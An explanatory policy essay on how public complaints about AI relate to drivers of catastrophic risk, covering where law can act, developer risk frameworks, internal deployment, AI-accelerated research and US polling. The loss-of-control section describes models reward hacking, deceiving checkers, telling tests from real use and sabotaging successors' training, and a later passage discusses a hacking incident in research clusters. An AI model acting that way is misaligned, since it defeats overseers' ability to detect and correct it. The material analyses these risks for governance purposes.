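# Public grievances about AI and the drivers of catastrophic AI risk

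## Where law can act on an AI system

Grievances about AI are complaints people voice in polls, protests, lawsuits and votes about problems such as lost jobs, fake images, chatbots that harm children, and higher electricity bills. Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that the technology contributes to mass death, permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. Grievances sometimes lead to laws. Whether such a law also lowers catastrophic risk depends largely on where it applies between the chip factory and the person harmed, because many parties handle an AI system along the way.

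The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 US law, requires certain websites and apps to remove an intimate image, including a fake nude, within 48 hours of a valid notice that the person in it never consented to its publication. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, enforces that duty. The site must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) noted. Removal can matter enormously to the person in the picture, but it doesn't change the abilities of the image model that produced it, and whoever runs the model can make another.

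### From chips to redress

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. Legislators need a somewhat longer sequence, because law can also act on the materials that go into a system and the injuries it causes.

The first point where law can act is the supply of chips and electricity. Training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, in data centers that need land and a lot of power. Some developers own this computing capacity, known as "compute", and others rent it from cloud companies.

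The next stage is training. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. Post-training adjusts the weights further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Developers also use this stage to teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

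A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Which models qualify changes over time, so statutes tend to use a proxy for capability. California's SB 53, a 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations for training, including later fine-tuning.

Testing overlaps with training. The developer, sometimes with outside help, checks whether the model can do things such as find security flaws in software or guide a novice through making a pathogen, and how easily users can get around its refusals. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, test results before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves afterwards, and it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use.

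Internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own model before or without public release, including for AI research, is the step that outsiders see least. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives durations of roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and six weeks for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was available inside the company from 24 February 2026 and became public knowledge on 7 April. The paper also counts internal versions of released models that have fewer safety filters or wider access. Staff may work with "helpful-only" variants, which comply with any request, and may let a model edit the company's code or launch training runs.

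Internal deployment also makes the sequence a loop, because a company can use its best model to design the next one. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment, since a company that does this decides, out of public view, what the public will get later and how soon.

A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can offer the model as a service, where customers send requests over the internet and the weights stay on servers the developer controls. The developer can then filter requests, keep logs and cut off customers. Alternatively, it can publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. This helps researchers and small firms, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, and its safeguards are easier to remove. A developer can also offer a service in versions with different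 safeguards. Anthropic released one model both as Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5, which lacks the relevant safeguards and goes only to a small number of trusted partners.

The next stage is the products that companies build on a model. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content filters. Firms other than the original developer also build products, and some of them retrain the model, which can undo a refusal that the developer put in. The products generate outputs such as essays, fake photographs and working malware, and some of these outputs cause harm. The last stage is redress, when a victim gets an image taken down or wins damages, or a prosecutor brings charges.

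### Four kinds of rule

Laws on AI take hold at different points along this sequence, and four kinds cover most of them.

- An input rule governs what AI development consumes, such as chips, electricity and land. Export controls on advanced chips are the standard example, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds quotas on chip production as a possible one.
- A developer rule governs how a company trains, tests, secures or releases a model. SB 53 is one: it obliges large frontier developers to publish, and follow, a plan for managing catastrophic risk.
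- An output rule governs what an AI system produces or what people do with the product. The 48-hour removal duty belongs here.
- After-the-fact liability makes someone pay once harm has occurred. California's SB 1047, which fell to a veto in September 2024, would have let the state's attorney general seek damages from a developer whose lack of reasonable care led to mass casualties or to more than $500 million in damage.

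Real laws mix these kinds of rule. SB 1047 was also a developer rule, because it required safety plans in advance. "Know your customer" checks would regulate an input by making cloud companies verify who rents their machines. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that these companies also supply the machines that run finished models, so the checks could in principle apply to everyday use. Privacy objections are stronger there, because monitoring would involve individual queries and not just a few enormous training runs.

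A developer rule doesn't have to be a statute either. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explained that President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the government early access to models and expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Two months later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. If that is right, it restricts releases about as firmly as a statute would. It is difficult to say more because the White House had not published the testing framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September, or when Conner wrote in October.

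### Three questions to ask of a law

A law's reach is how far it changes one or more drivers of catastrophic risk, which are conditions that raise that risk, such as dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards or a race between developers. Reach can mostly be judged by which step the law binds, whether it covers the most capable models and their internal use, and whether it acts before harm occurs.

The step at which law acts matters because some dangers are already in the weights by the time a customer sees the product. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if a model develops a tendency to deceive people, it will probably do so in training, and the user will generally have little ability to detect it. A duty on users then falls on the wrong party, who may also be the victim.

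In theory, rules on products alone can even make matters worse. A co-author of Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari described their game-theoretic model of this in Fast Company Middle East. In the model, one company develops a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a market. Each decides how much to spend on safety and on performance, and a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both. Weak requirements on the adapting company alone can backfire because the developer changes its own choices in response. The model does not measure the effects of any actual law, so it shows how such rules could backfire but not how often they do.

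Rules on later stages can also affect earlier ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that heavy rules on the use of AI deter customers, which burdens developers. An output rule may therefore slow frontier development a little by reducing developers' revenue, but it gives them no particular reason to test for dangerous capabilities or guard their models' weights.

Which AI systems a law covers often depends on its definitions, including any compute threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 training operations. Much of its performance came from new training methods and extra computation when answering, neither of which a count of training operations captures well. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also doubts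 that a threshold based only on compute can work over the longer term. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather cover companies than models, and give the example of any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

A law that regulates AI deployment can miss internal use, depending on how it defines "deploy". The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress, would forbid developers to deploy an advanced system that has not complied with its evaluation program, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that the ban would not apply to a model used only internally, however capable it is. SB 53 defines "deploy" similarly but has separate rules for internal use. A large developer must address internal use in its plan and send the state a summary of its internal risk assessments,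 by default every three months. The law also requires developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", but it doesn't define "extensively". The duties on internal use apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, so an independent lab that kept its best model to itself and sold almost nothing could avoid them.

*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on an ARI framework that would make companies tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models.

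A takedown duty starts only when the victim complains. SB 53's incident reports also come after the event, within 15 days of the developer discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A report can still prevent the next incident. For the harms at issue here, acting afterwards may be too late, because nobody can recall stolen or published weights and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Liability payments also come after the harm, but the prospect of paying may make a developer careful years earlier. How careful depends on whether its managers think a court would ever hold them responsible, so liability only partly counts as acting before the harm.

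Favourable answers to all three questions do not guarantee that a law will have much reach, because it may require little. Delaney and colleagues note that SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act make developers describe their safety practices and comply with their own plans, but set no minimum standard for those plans. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) reported in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require a yearly independent audit of compliance. An audit makes it harder for developers to ignore their plans, but does less to improve plans that were weak to begin with.

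### An invented law

Suppose scammers in some state are calling elderly people using cloned voices of their grandchildren. The legislature responds with a Voice Protection Act. Any company that offers a voice generator to residents must check, before launch, that the product refuses to copy a real person's voice without consent. If the product copies one without consent anyway, the company owes each victim $10,000.

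The act regulates AI at the product stage and adds a small testing duty and some liability. It covers the most capable models only incidentally. A frontier model with a voice feature falls under it, but the developer can comply by filtering that feature without changing the weights. Internal use is not covered because the duty begins when a company offers a product to residents. The act applies before harm occurs, but the harm it prevents is voice cloning, so its reach over catastrophic risk is close to zero. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be just as able to do so after the developer complied.

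A second version of the bill could add a clause requiring any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to let outside testers examine it for dangerous capabilities, and to fix what they find, before its own staff use the model for AI research. This clause would govern testing and internal use, cover most frontier models (a successor to o1-mini might fall below the threshold), and take effect before anyone is hurt. Its reach would be considerable if the testers were competent. A third version, backed by the same public anger as the other two, could drop the requirement to fix what the testers find. It would lose much of that reach, because the developer could start using the model immediately, even if testers had found a danger.

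A law's reach does not determine whether it is a good law. The original Voice Protection Act has a short reach, but it might save thousands of people from losing their savings, and a legislature could be right to pass it and stop there. A strict cap on chip production would reach further and slow the most capable models, but it would also slow any medical research that depends on them.

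## What drives catastrophic AI risk

Researchers and developers who worry about an AI catastrophe mostly describe three ways it could happen: someone uses a model to carry out a biological or cyber attack, people lose control of AI systems that act on their own, or a small group uses AI to seize extreme power and keep it.

Developers see their models first, so their risk frameworks are a reasonable place to start. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for automated research, and for "misaligned" systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Both documents are voluntary and the companies can change them; Anthropic's is on its ninth version since September 2023.

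### Biological and cyber attacks

In one possible biological attack, a group that wants to kill many people gets help from a capable AI model, either by bypassing a public product's safeguards or by running stolen or openly published weights. The model supplies knowledge the group lacks, such as why a lab procedure keeps failing. The group obtains materials, makes the pathogen and releases it, and health authorities fail to contain the outbreak.

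Anthropic has two thresholds for a model's ability to help people build catastrophic weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the world-leading specialists (there may be only hundreds) whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

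It is hard to tell how close models are to either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as a precaution, several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. Difficulty getting materials may still stop many attackers. The same report found potential for misuse in 23% of high-performing biological AI tools. A law that covers only models above a high compute threshold could miss such tools.

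Laws could interrupt this route by requiring developers to test models for dangerous biological knowledge, add strong safeguards before release, and protect the weights from theft. The decision to publish weights matters most because it cannot be reversed. Governments can also act outside the AI industry, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which works whichever model the attacker used.

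In a cyberattack, the attacker finds a flaw in some software, writes code to exploit it, and moves through the network to something valuable, such as the controls of a power grid. When the safety report came out in February 2026, AI mostly helped with the preparatory stages, as the law blog Inside Privacy noted. TechInformed quoted the report's finding that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without humans. That finding was soon out of date, because in August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the higher of the two risk levels in its framework. It had rated its earlier models no higher than "High".

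Cyber capability is hard to regulate because defenders need it too. The same model can help criminals and defenders find software flaws, so a blanket restriction could leave software less secure. One option is to give trusted defenders access first, which a law could require when a model is released.

### Loss of control

Losing control of an AI system would probably start in training. Developers reward a model for results, and it may learn to collect the reward without doing what they wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. It may also learn to deceive the people who check its work. Tests might not reveal this if the model can tell a test from real use. The developers then give the model access to their code, their computers and the training of the next model. If the model sabotages that work and nobody notices, its successors may be more capable and less trustworthy. Eventually,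 people may be unable to correct or shut down systems they depend on.

Anthropic's threshold for this risk requires only a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge, combined with heavy reliance on the system and wide access to sensitive assets. The company expects the danger to appear first inside AI companies and later among governments and other high-stakes users. Inside an AI company, a model could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety.

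At the High level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against deceptive or unpredictable behaviour when staff use a model heavily for research. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts doubted whether the company had properly put these safeguards in place. In August, the company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), which describes its response to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence about Astra, a model it had not yet released.

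OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored every training run and other use of models with tools. After the incident, it paused work in its research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet. It also stopped one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Under the new system, if an alert points to a serious breach, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

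All of this involved models in training or internal use, so rules on products would not have helped. To block this route, legislators would have to require testing before internal use, limits on what a model can access, monitoring, and quick reporting of incidents.

### Extreme concentration of power

People who seize power have always needed helpers. A general who stages a coup needs soldiers to follow orders, and a president who rigs an election needs officials to look away. If AI systems could do this work, a small group that controlled them could seize power without those helpers. The group might be the leadership of an AI company far ahead of its rivals, or a government that had taken over such a company. It could work on weapons, surveillance or persuasion using versions of its AI systems that refuse nothing, and build up an advantage before outsiders knew those versions existed.

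The frameworks cover concentration of power less fully. OpenAI's three tracked categories do not include it. Anthropic touches on it in the threshold for automated research, which mentions rapid disruption to the global balance of power. Once a model crosses that threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry be able to show that even malicious insiders, explicitly including the CEO, could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to follow this recommendation unilaterally.

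Laws could address this route by regulating the internal use of AI, for example by requiring audits that cover executives and protecting employees who report abuses. They could also limit how governments use AI in armies, police forces and intelligence agencies. Safeguards for ordinary customers do little here, because the people who pose this risk control the unrestricted version.

### Competition

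Competition between developers makes every route to catastrophe more likely because safety work is expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. A rival that skips the monitoring can use the computing power it saves to build a better model.

Competition between developers led Anthropic to change its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the first version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next risk level. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

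This argument obviously suits a company in the race, but it is hard to dismiss if the company's rivals really would carry on. It implies that a rule binding every frontier developer can achieve something that voluntary promises cannot. Anthropic itself says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide whether each developer's case for safety is good enough, and for countries to harmonise their standards. A purely national rule would not bind foreign competitors. OpenAI's two-week pause suggests that a company can slow down alone for a while, though two weeks is much shorter than a delay that would lose it the lead.

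### AI that speeds up AI research

Automated AI research is the other driver common to all three routes. If models do more of the work of building better models, dangerous capabilities arrive sooner and everyone has less time to prepare. This automation could also turn one company's small lead into a large one.

The best-known measure of progress here comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about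 one hour in March 2025.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are tidier than real work, and that its human times reflect someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who lacks a regular employee's background knowledge. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can replace an employee for three days. The trend in horizons is more certain than any particular number of hours. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

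Models also do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At the research group Epoch AI, Hong tried six models on the organisation's own work, and none met its standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

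Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that forecasters have badly overestimated what AI does in practice. Naam compared an extrapolation of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave a task length of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for research tasks. Some of the gap may reflect differences in the tasks, a few of which may have been impossible, and Anthropic could be ahead of both companies. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to treat METR's hours as the length of everyday work tasks that AI can reliably handle.

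### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Risk depends on how much AI speeds up research as a whole, which METR has also tried to measure. A small team spent 11 weeks examining data from Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's (2026) summary of the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their previous pace. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

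The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and only 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check the rest of the evidence because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of what the team found most informative. Even the people who saw it found several plausible interpretations for much of it.

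Anthropic defines doubling the rate of AI progress as making two years' worth of progress in one. In its example of a normal year, training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would mean a gain of about 81 times (9 × 9) in a year. If compute still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

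In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) extends the calculation to algorithmic progress two to three times as fast as before. Researchers need computing power for their experiments as well as time. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so this speedup takes four to nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times the labour. Anthropic staff informally report that they are about twelve times as productive. The match is suggestive, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra's estimate depends heavily on how much experiments need extra computing power.

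METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a controlled pilot, gives a smaller number for a narrower question. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had AI help, so this is the gain from using the newer model instead of the older one.

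Anthropic treats a doubling of overall progress as "dramatic acceleration" if automation is a plausible cause and the upward trend seems likely to continue. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks the company has already met it.

If that is even roughly right, a lot of the risk builds up during internal use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the acceleration is clear only when the data include models the company has not released. To address the risk before release, a law would have to cover internal use directly or limit the chips that both training and experiments require.

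### When a grievance is also a driver

Some researchers think a catastrophe could also grow out of ordinary social damage, although the routes above seem unrelated to common grievances such as fake nudes and electricity bills. Heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* noted that the safety report itself counts effects on the job market and threats to human autonomy as systemic risks.

The best-known argument of this kind is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors. It runs roughly as follows.

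1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in most of these roles.
3. Competition pushes companies and governments to use the substitute, including those that would prefer not to.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them. Formal powers such as the vote survive for a time, but there is less behind them.
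5. The losses reinforce each other. Wealth that no longer depends on workers, for instance, can buy political influence, which people then cannot use to repair the economy.
6. At some point people can no longer reverse the process, and humanity has permanently lost control of its future.

People could lose power to AI without any AI system planning it, and *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this could happen without any single breakthrough in capability. Job loss matters because people have influence as workers. They can strike, quit or refuse an order, and a government that depends on their taxes has to listen to them. Someone who complains that AI is taking jobs may therefore be complaining about a driver of catastrophic risk, even if their immediate worry is paying the rent.

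The remedy for job loss depends on which part of it causes the harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, but there the harm is that AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford basic needs. Much of the remedy would then be to make sure those needs are met, which a guaranteed income might do. A guaranteed income would do much less about Kulveit and co-authors' first premise, because a state that is funded by taxes on AI companies and pays everyone an allowance still doesn't need its citizens' work.

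The fourth premise seems the weakest. Retired people do not work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments protect their pensions. A defender could answer that retired people live among workers, in states that still depend on labour, and that there has never been a country where almost nobody's work matters. Oil-rich states that tax their citizens lightly are a partial comparison. Some of these states are not very responsive to their citizens, but Norway has plenty of oil and a healthy democracy.

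The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe comes from an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative one happens when smaller disruptions wear down a society until it collapses after a shock it might once have survived. If accumulative risks are included, more public grievances could count as drivers of catastrophe. Fake videos may erode trust in news and elections, surveillance may weaken political opposition, and job losses may destabilise the economy.

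Some public grievances about AI are more clearly linked to catastrophic risk than others. Mass job replacement has the clearest mechanism. Fake political videos can contribute by eroding public trust, while fake nudes do terrible harm to the people depicted but don't obviously weaken a society's ability to survive a crisis. Chatbots that harm children might count if dependence on AI companions spread widely enough to change how people form their views, but most parents are complaining about something very different. Higher electricity bills are hard to connect to catastrophic risk at all. Opposition to data centers can still affect a driver of that risk, whatever the opponents' motives, because it restricts an input to AI development.

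Almost any social problem weakens resilience a little, so a loose definition of "driver" would include every grievance and no longer be useful. Showing that a grievance is a driver requires a specific causal chain from the harm to an irreversible outcome, and some reason to think that ordinary politics will not interrupt it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts focused on mechanisms, points out that both assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. Public backlash is one thing that could interrupt that progress. People notice when they lose their jobs, and for now they can still vote. If Kulveit and co-authors are right, backlash works best early, before the losses have weakened the political power it depends on.

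### Present and extreme harms

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender are among the most prominent critics of treating extreme risk as a subject of its own. In *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is 'superintelligence' near?"), an essay for MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, Gebru and Bender (2026) argue that talk of a "runaway model" blames a product for what a company did. They see the summer's hacking incident as a security failure.

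OpenAI's account partly supports them. Much of the company's response was ordinary computer security work, such as removing vulnerable shared services and reducing access rights. But such an incident requires both a weak barrier and a model that can get through it, and models are getting better at getting through.

In this case the disagreement has little effect on what the law should require, because people who blame the company and people who fear the model can both support a duty to secure the company's research systems. They disagree about measures that make sense only if much more dangerous systems are coming, such as a cap on chips, and about which problems legislators should prioritize.

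### If AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason to question the focus on models. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to test products, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. On this view, a highly capable model does not automatically have much power, and people have time to decide how much to give it.

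Their argument about misuse matters most for comparing grievances with drivers. Whether a model's output is dangerous often depends on context that the model lacks. The same persuasive email may be marketing or an attempt to steal a password. They therefore put the main defences downstream, in spam filters, secure browsers and well-maintained software, and want governments to build resilience. They also warn that confining powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

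If they are right, rules on how people use AI matter more for catastrophic risk than the previous section suggested, and the mismatch between that risk and public anger is smaller, though it remains. A takedown law for intimate images is one such rule, but it addresses a different harm. Resilience against a pandemic depends on DNA screening, disease surveillance and vaccines, which people rarely bring up when they complain about AI.

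The weak results on open-ended tasks support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Newsroom America reported that Kapoor was not surprised by METR's results on these tasks and welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. Naam's data from OpenAI and Google also support their view, suggesting that success on benchmarks carries over to messy work more slowly than forecasters expected.

The main difficulty for their view is that AI companies use their own models internally. A company does not have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt its model before using it to build the next one, and it has a strong incentive to move fast. Filters in other companies' products also do not protect anyone from a model that misbehaves inside a research cluster. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the AI industry, which produces the risk, is an exception to slow adoption, though they do not refute slow adoption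 across the wider economy.

Downstream defences also work better against some dangers than others. Phishing happens every day, so defenders learn from each attempt, and a single failure is usually survivable. An engineered pandemic might happen only once, which would leave defenders no earlier attempts to learn from. For that kind of harm, it is worth having both limits on the model and downstream defences, because neither looks reliable enough alone.

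The table sets the main drivers against the steps where law could act on them.

| Driver | Route it feeds | Where law could act | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that can help make biological or chemical weapons | Misuse | Testing, release, DNA sales | Outside tests before release; screening of DNA orders |
| Models that are very good at hacking | Misuse, loss of control | Testing, internal use, release | Early access for defenders |
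| Weights that attackers can steal or anyone can download | Misuse | Training, internal use, release | Security standards; conditions on publishing weights |
| Misaligned models with wide access | Loss of control | Testing, internal use | Isolation and monitoring before staff use a model |
| A few people in control of the best models | Concentration of power | Internal use, government use | Audits that cover executives |
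| AI that speeds up AI research | All three | Chips, internal use | Outside review once research speeds up past a set level |
| Competition between developers | All three | Chips, training, testing, release | The same safety duties for every frontier developer |
| Institutions that no longer need people | Gradual disempowerment | Products and their use at work | Limits on replacing people in key public roles |
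| Weak defences outside the AI industry | Misuse | Use of products, public infrastructure | Duties to fix flaws in critical software |

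## What the public objects to

Most complaints about AI concern work, privacy, fake videos, schools or electricity bills. Polls of Americans show roughly how common each complaint is, though the results depend a lot on the question.

### Five surveys of the overall mood

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys, all with random samples. One pollster called randomly generated phone numbers, and the other four used panels recruited at random, mostly by post. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because these can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the research organisation Pew asked its random panel the same question, 3% agreed.

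More people were negative than positive in all five surveys, but the size of the gap depends on whether they could choose a middle answer. In the Pew survey reported in McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose "equally concerned and excited". Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) report polls that asked people to choose between two sides. Their negative shares were close to Pew's, at 55% and 57%, but their positive shares were much higher, at 34% and 42%.

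The surveys asked different questions in different months, so this isn't a clean test. But it suggests that many people in the middle lean towards AI when they have to choose, and that Pew's ratio of more than five worried people to each excited one makes opinion look more lopsided than it is. An earlier wave of the fourth survey, described in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, fits this less neatly, because it also offered a middle answer and only 42% of people gave a negative one.

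| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life, more excited, or equally both | 52% concerned, 9% excited, 37% both |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | Negative, positive or a middle answer | 9% positive, a larger share negative |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | More harm than good in daily life, or more good than harm | 55% harm, 34% good |
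| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | In the February–March wave, a scale from very negative to very positive | More negative than positive; 42% to 17% in the earlier wave |
| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good |

People have become more worried about AI since 2021, when Pew found about two worried people for each excited one. The worried share has since risen by 15 points. Pew has also changed the wording of its question, which in 2021 included a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs", but that change probably can't explain such a large rise.

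People also think AI is worse for society than for themselves. In the ABC News poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a Pew survey from February, in which 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 31% expected a negative effect on themselves.

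### The most common complaints

The table ranks specific complaints by the share of American adults who agreed when a pollster suggested them. The two data center figures are calculations. In March, 65% of adults told Quinnipiac University that they opposed an AI data center in their community, and 72% of those opponents, or about 47% of all adults, gave electricity costs as one reason.

| Complaint | Share | Source |
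|---|---|---|
| High risk of AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | ABC News |
| Fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 71% | McClain and Park |
| Personal information will be less secure | About 70% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| More harm than good in education | 64% | Quinnipiac University |
| High risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions | 62% | ABC News |
| High risk of more economic inequality | 54% | ABC News |
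| Against a local data center, partly because of electricity costs | 47% | Quinnipiac University |
| Against a local data center, partly because of water use | 42% | Quinnipiac University |

The questions differ too much for a gap of a few points to mean anything. Polls that ask about several effects in the same way give a fairer ranking, and in two of these, concern about privacy or security ranked above concern about jobs. In an April Fox News poll of registered voters, 63% said AI hurts privacy, 56% said it hurts job creation and 42% said it hurts the national economy (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). In the ABC News poll, hacking ranked above job losses, which 65% rated a high risk.

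Hacking is the only complaint near the top of the table that is also plainly a driver of catastrophic risk. People who rate it a high risk may be thinking of their bank accounts rather than the power grid, but the same capability threatens both.

Worry about jobs has grown quickly. The share of adults who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University. White-collar and blue-collar workers gave almost the same answer. Far fewer employed people worried that AI might make their own job obsolete, but that share also rose, from 21% to 30% in a year.

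More people report worry when questions about personal risk are broader. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 41% of employed people were worried about losing their job or having their hours cut. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, which Konduparty described in the American Bazaar, 53% of all adults were worried that AI could put them or someone else in their household out of work. These fears are still considerably less common than the belief that other people will lose their jobs.

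The share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in education has also risen, from 54% in April 2025 to 64%, but they split almost evenly on health care. The education question doesn't separate cheating or weaker learning from the dangers of chatbots, so it is a poor measure of concern about child safety. On that subject, the Seismic Foundation, a campaign group, surveyed five countries and found that 69% of parents worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

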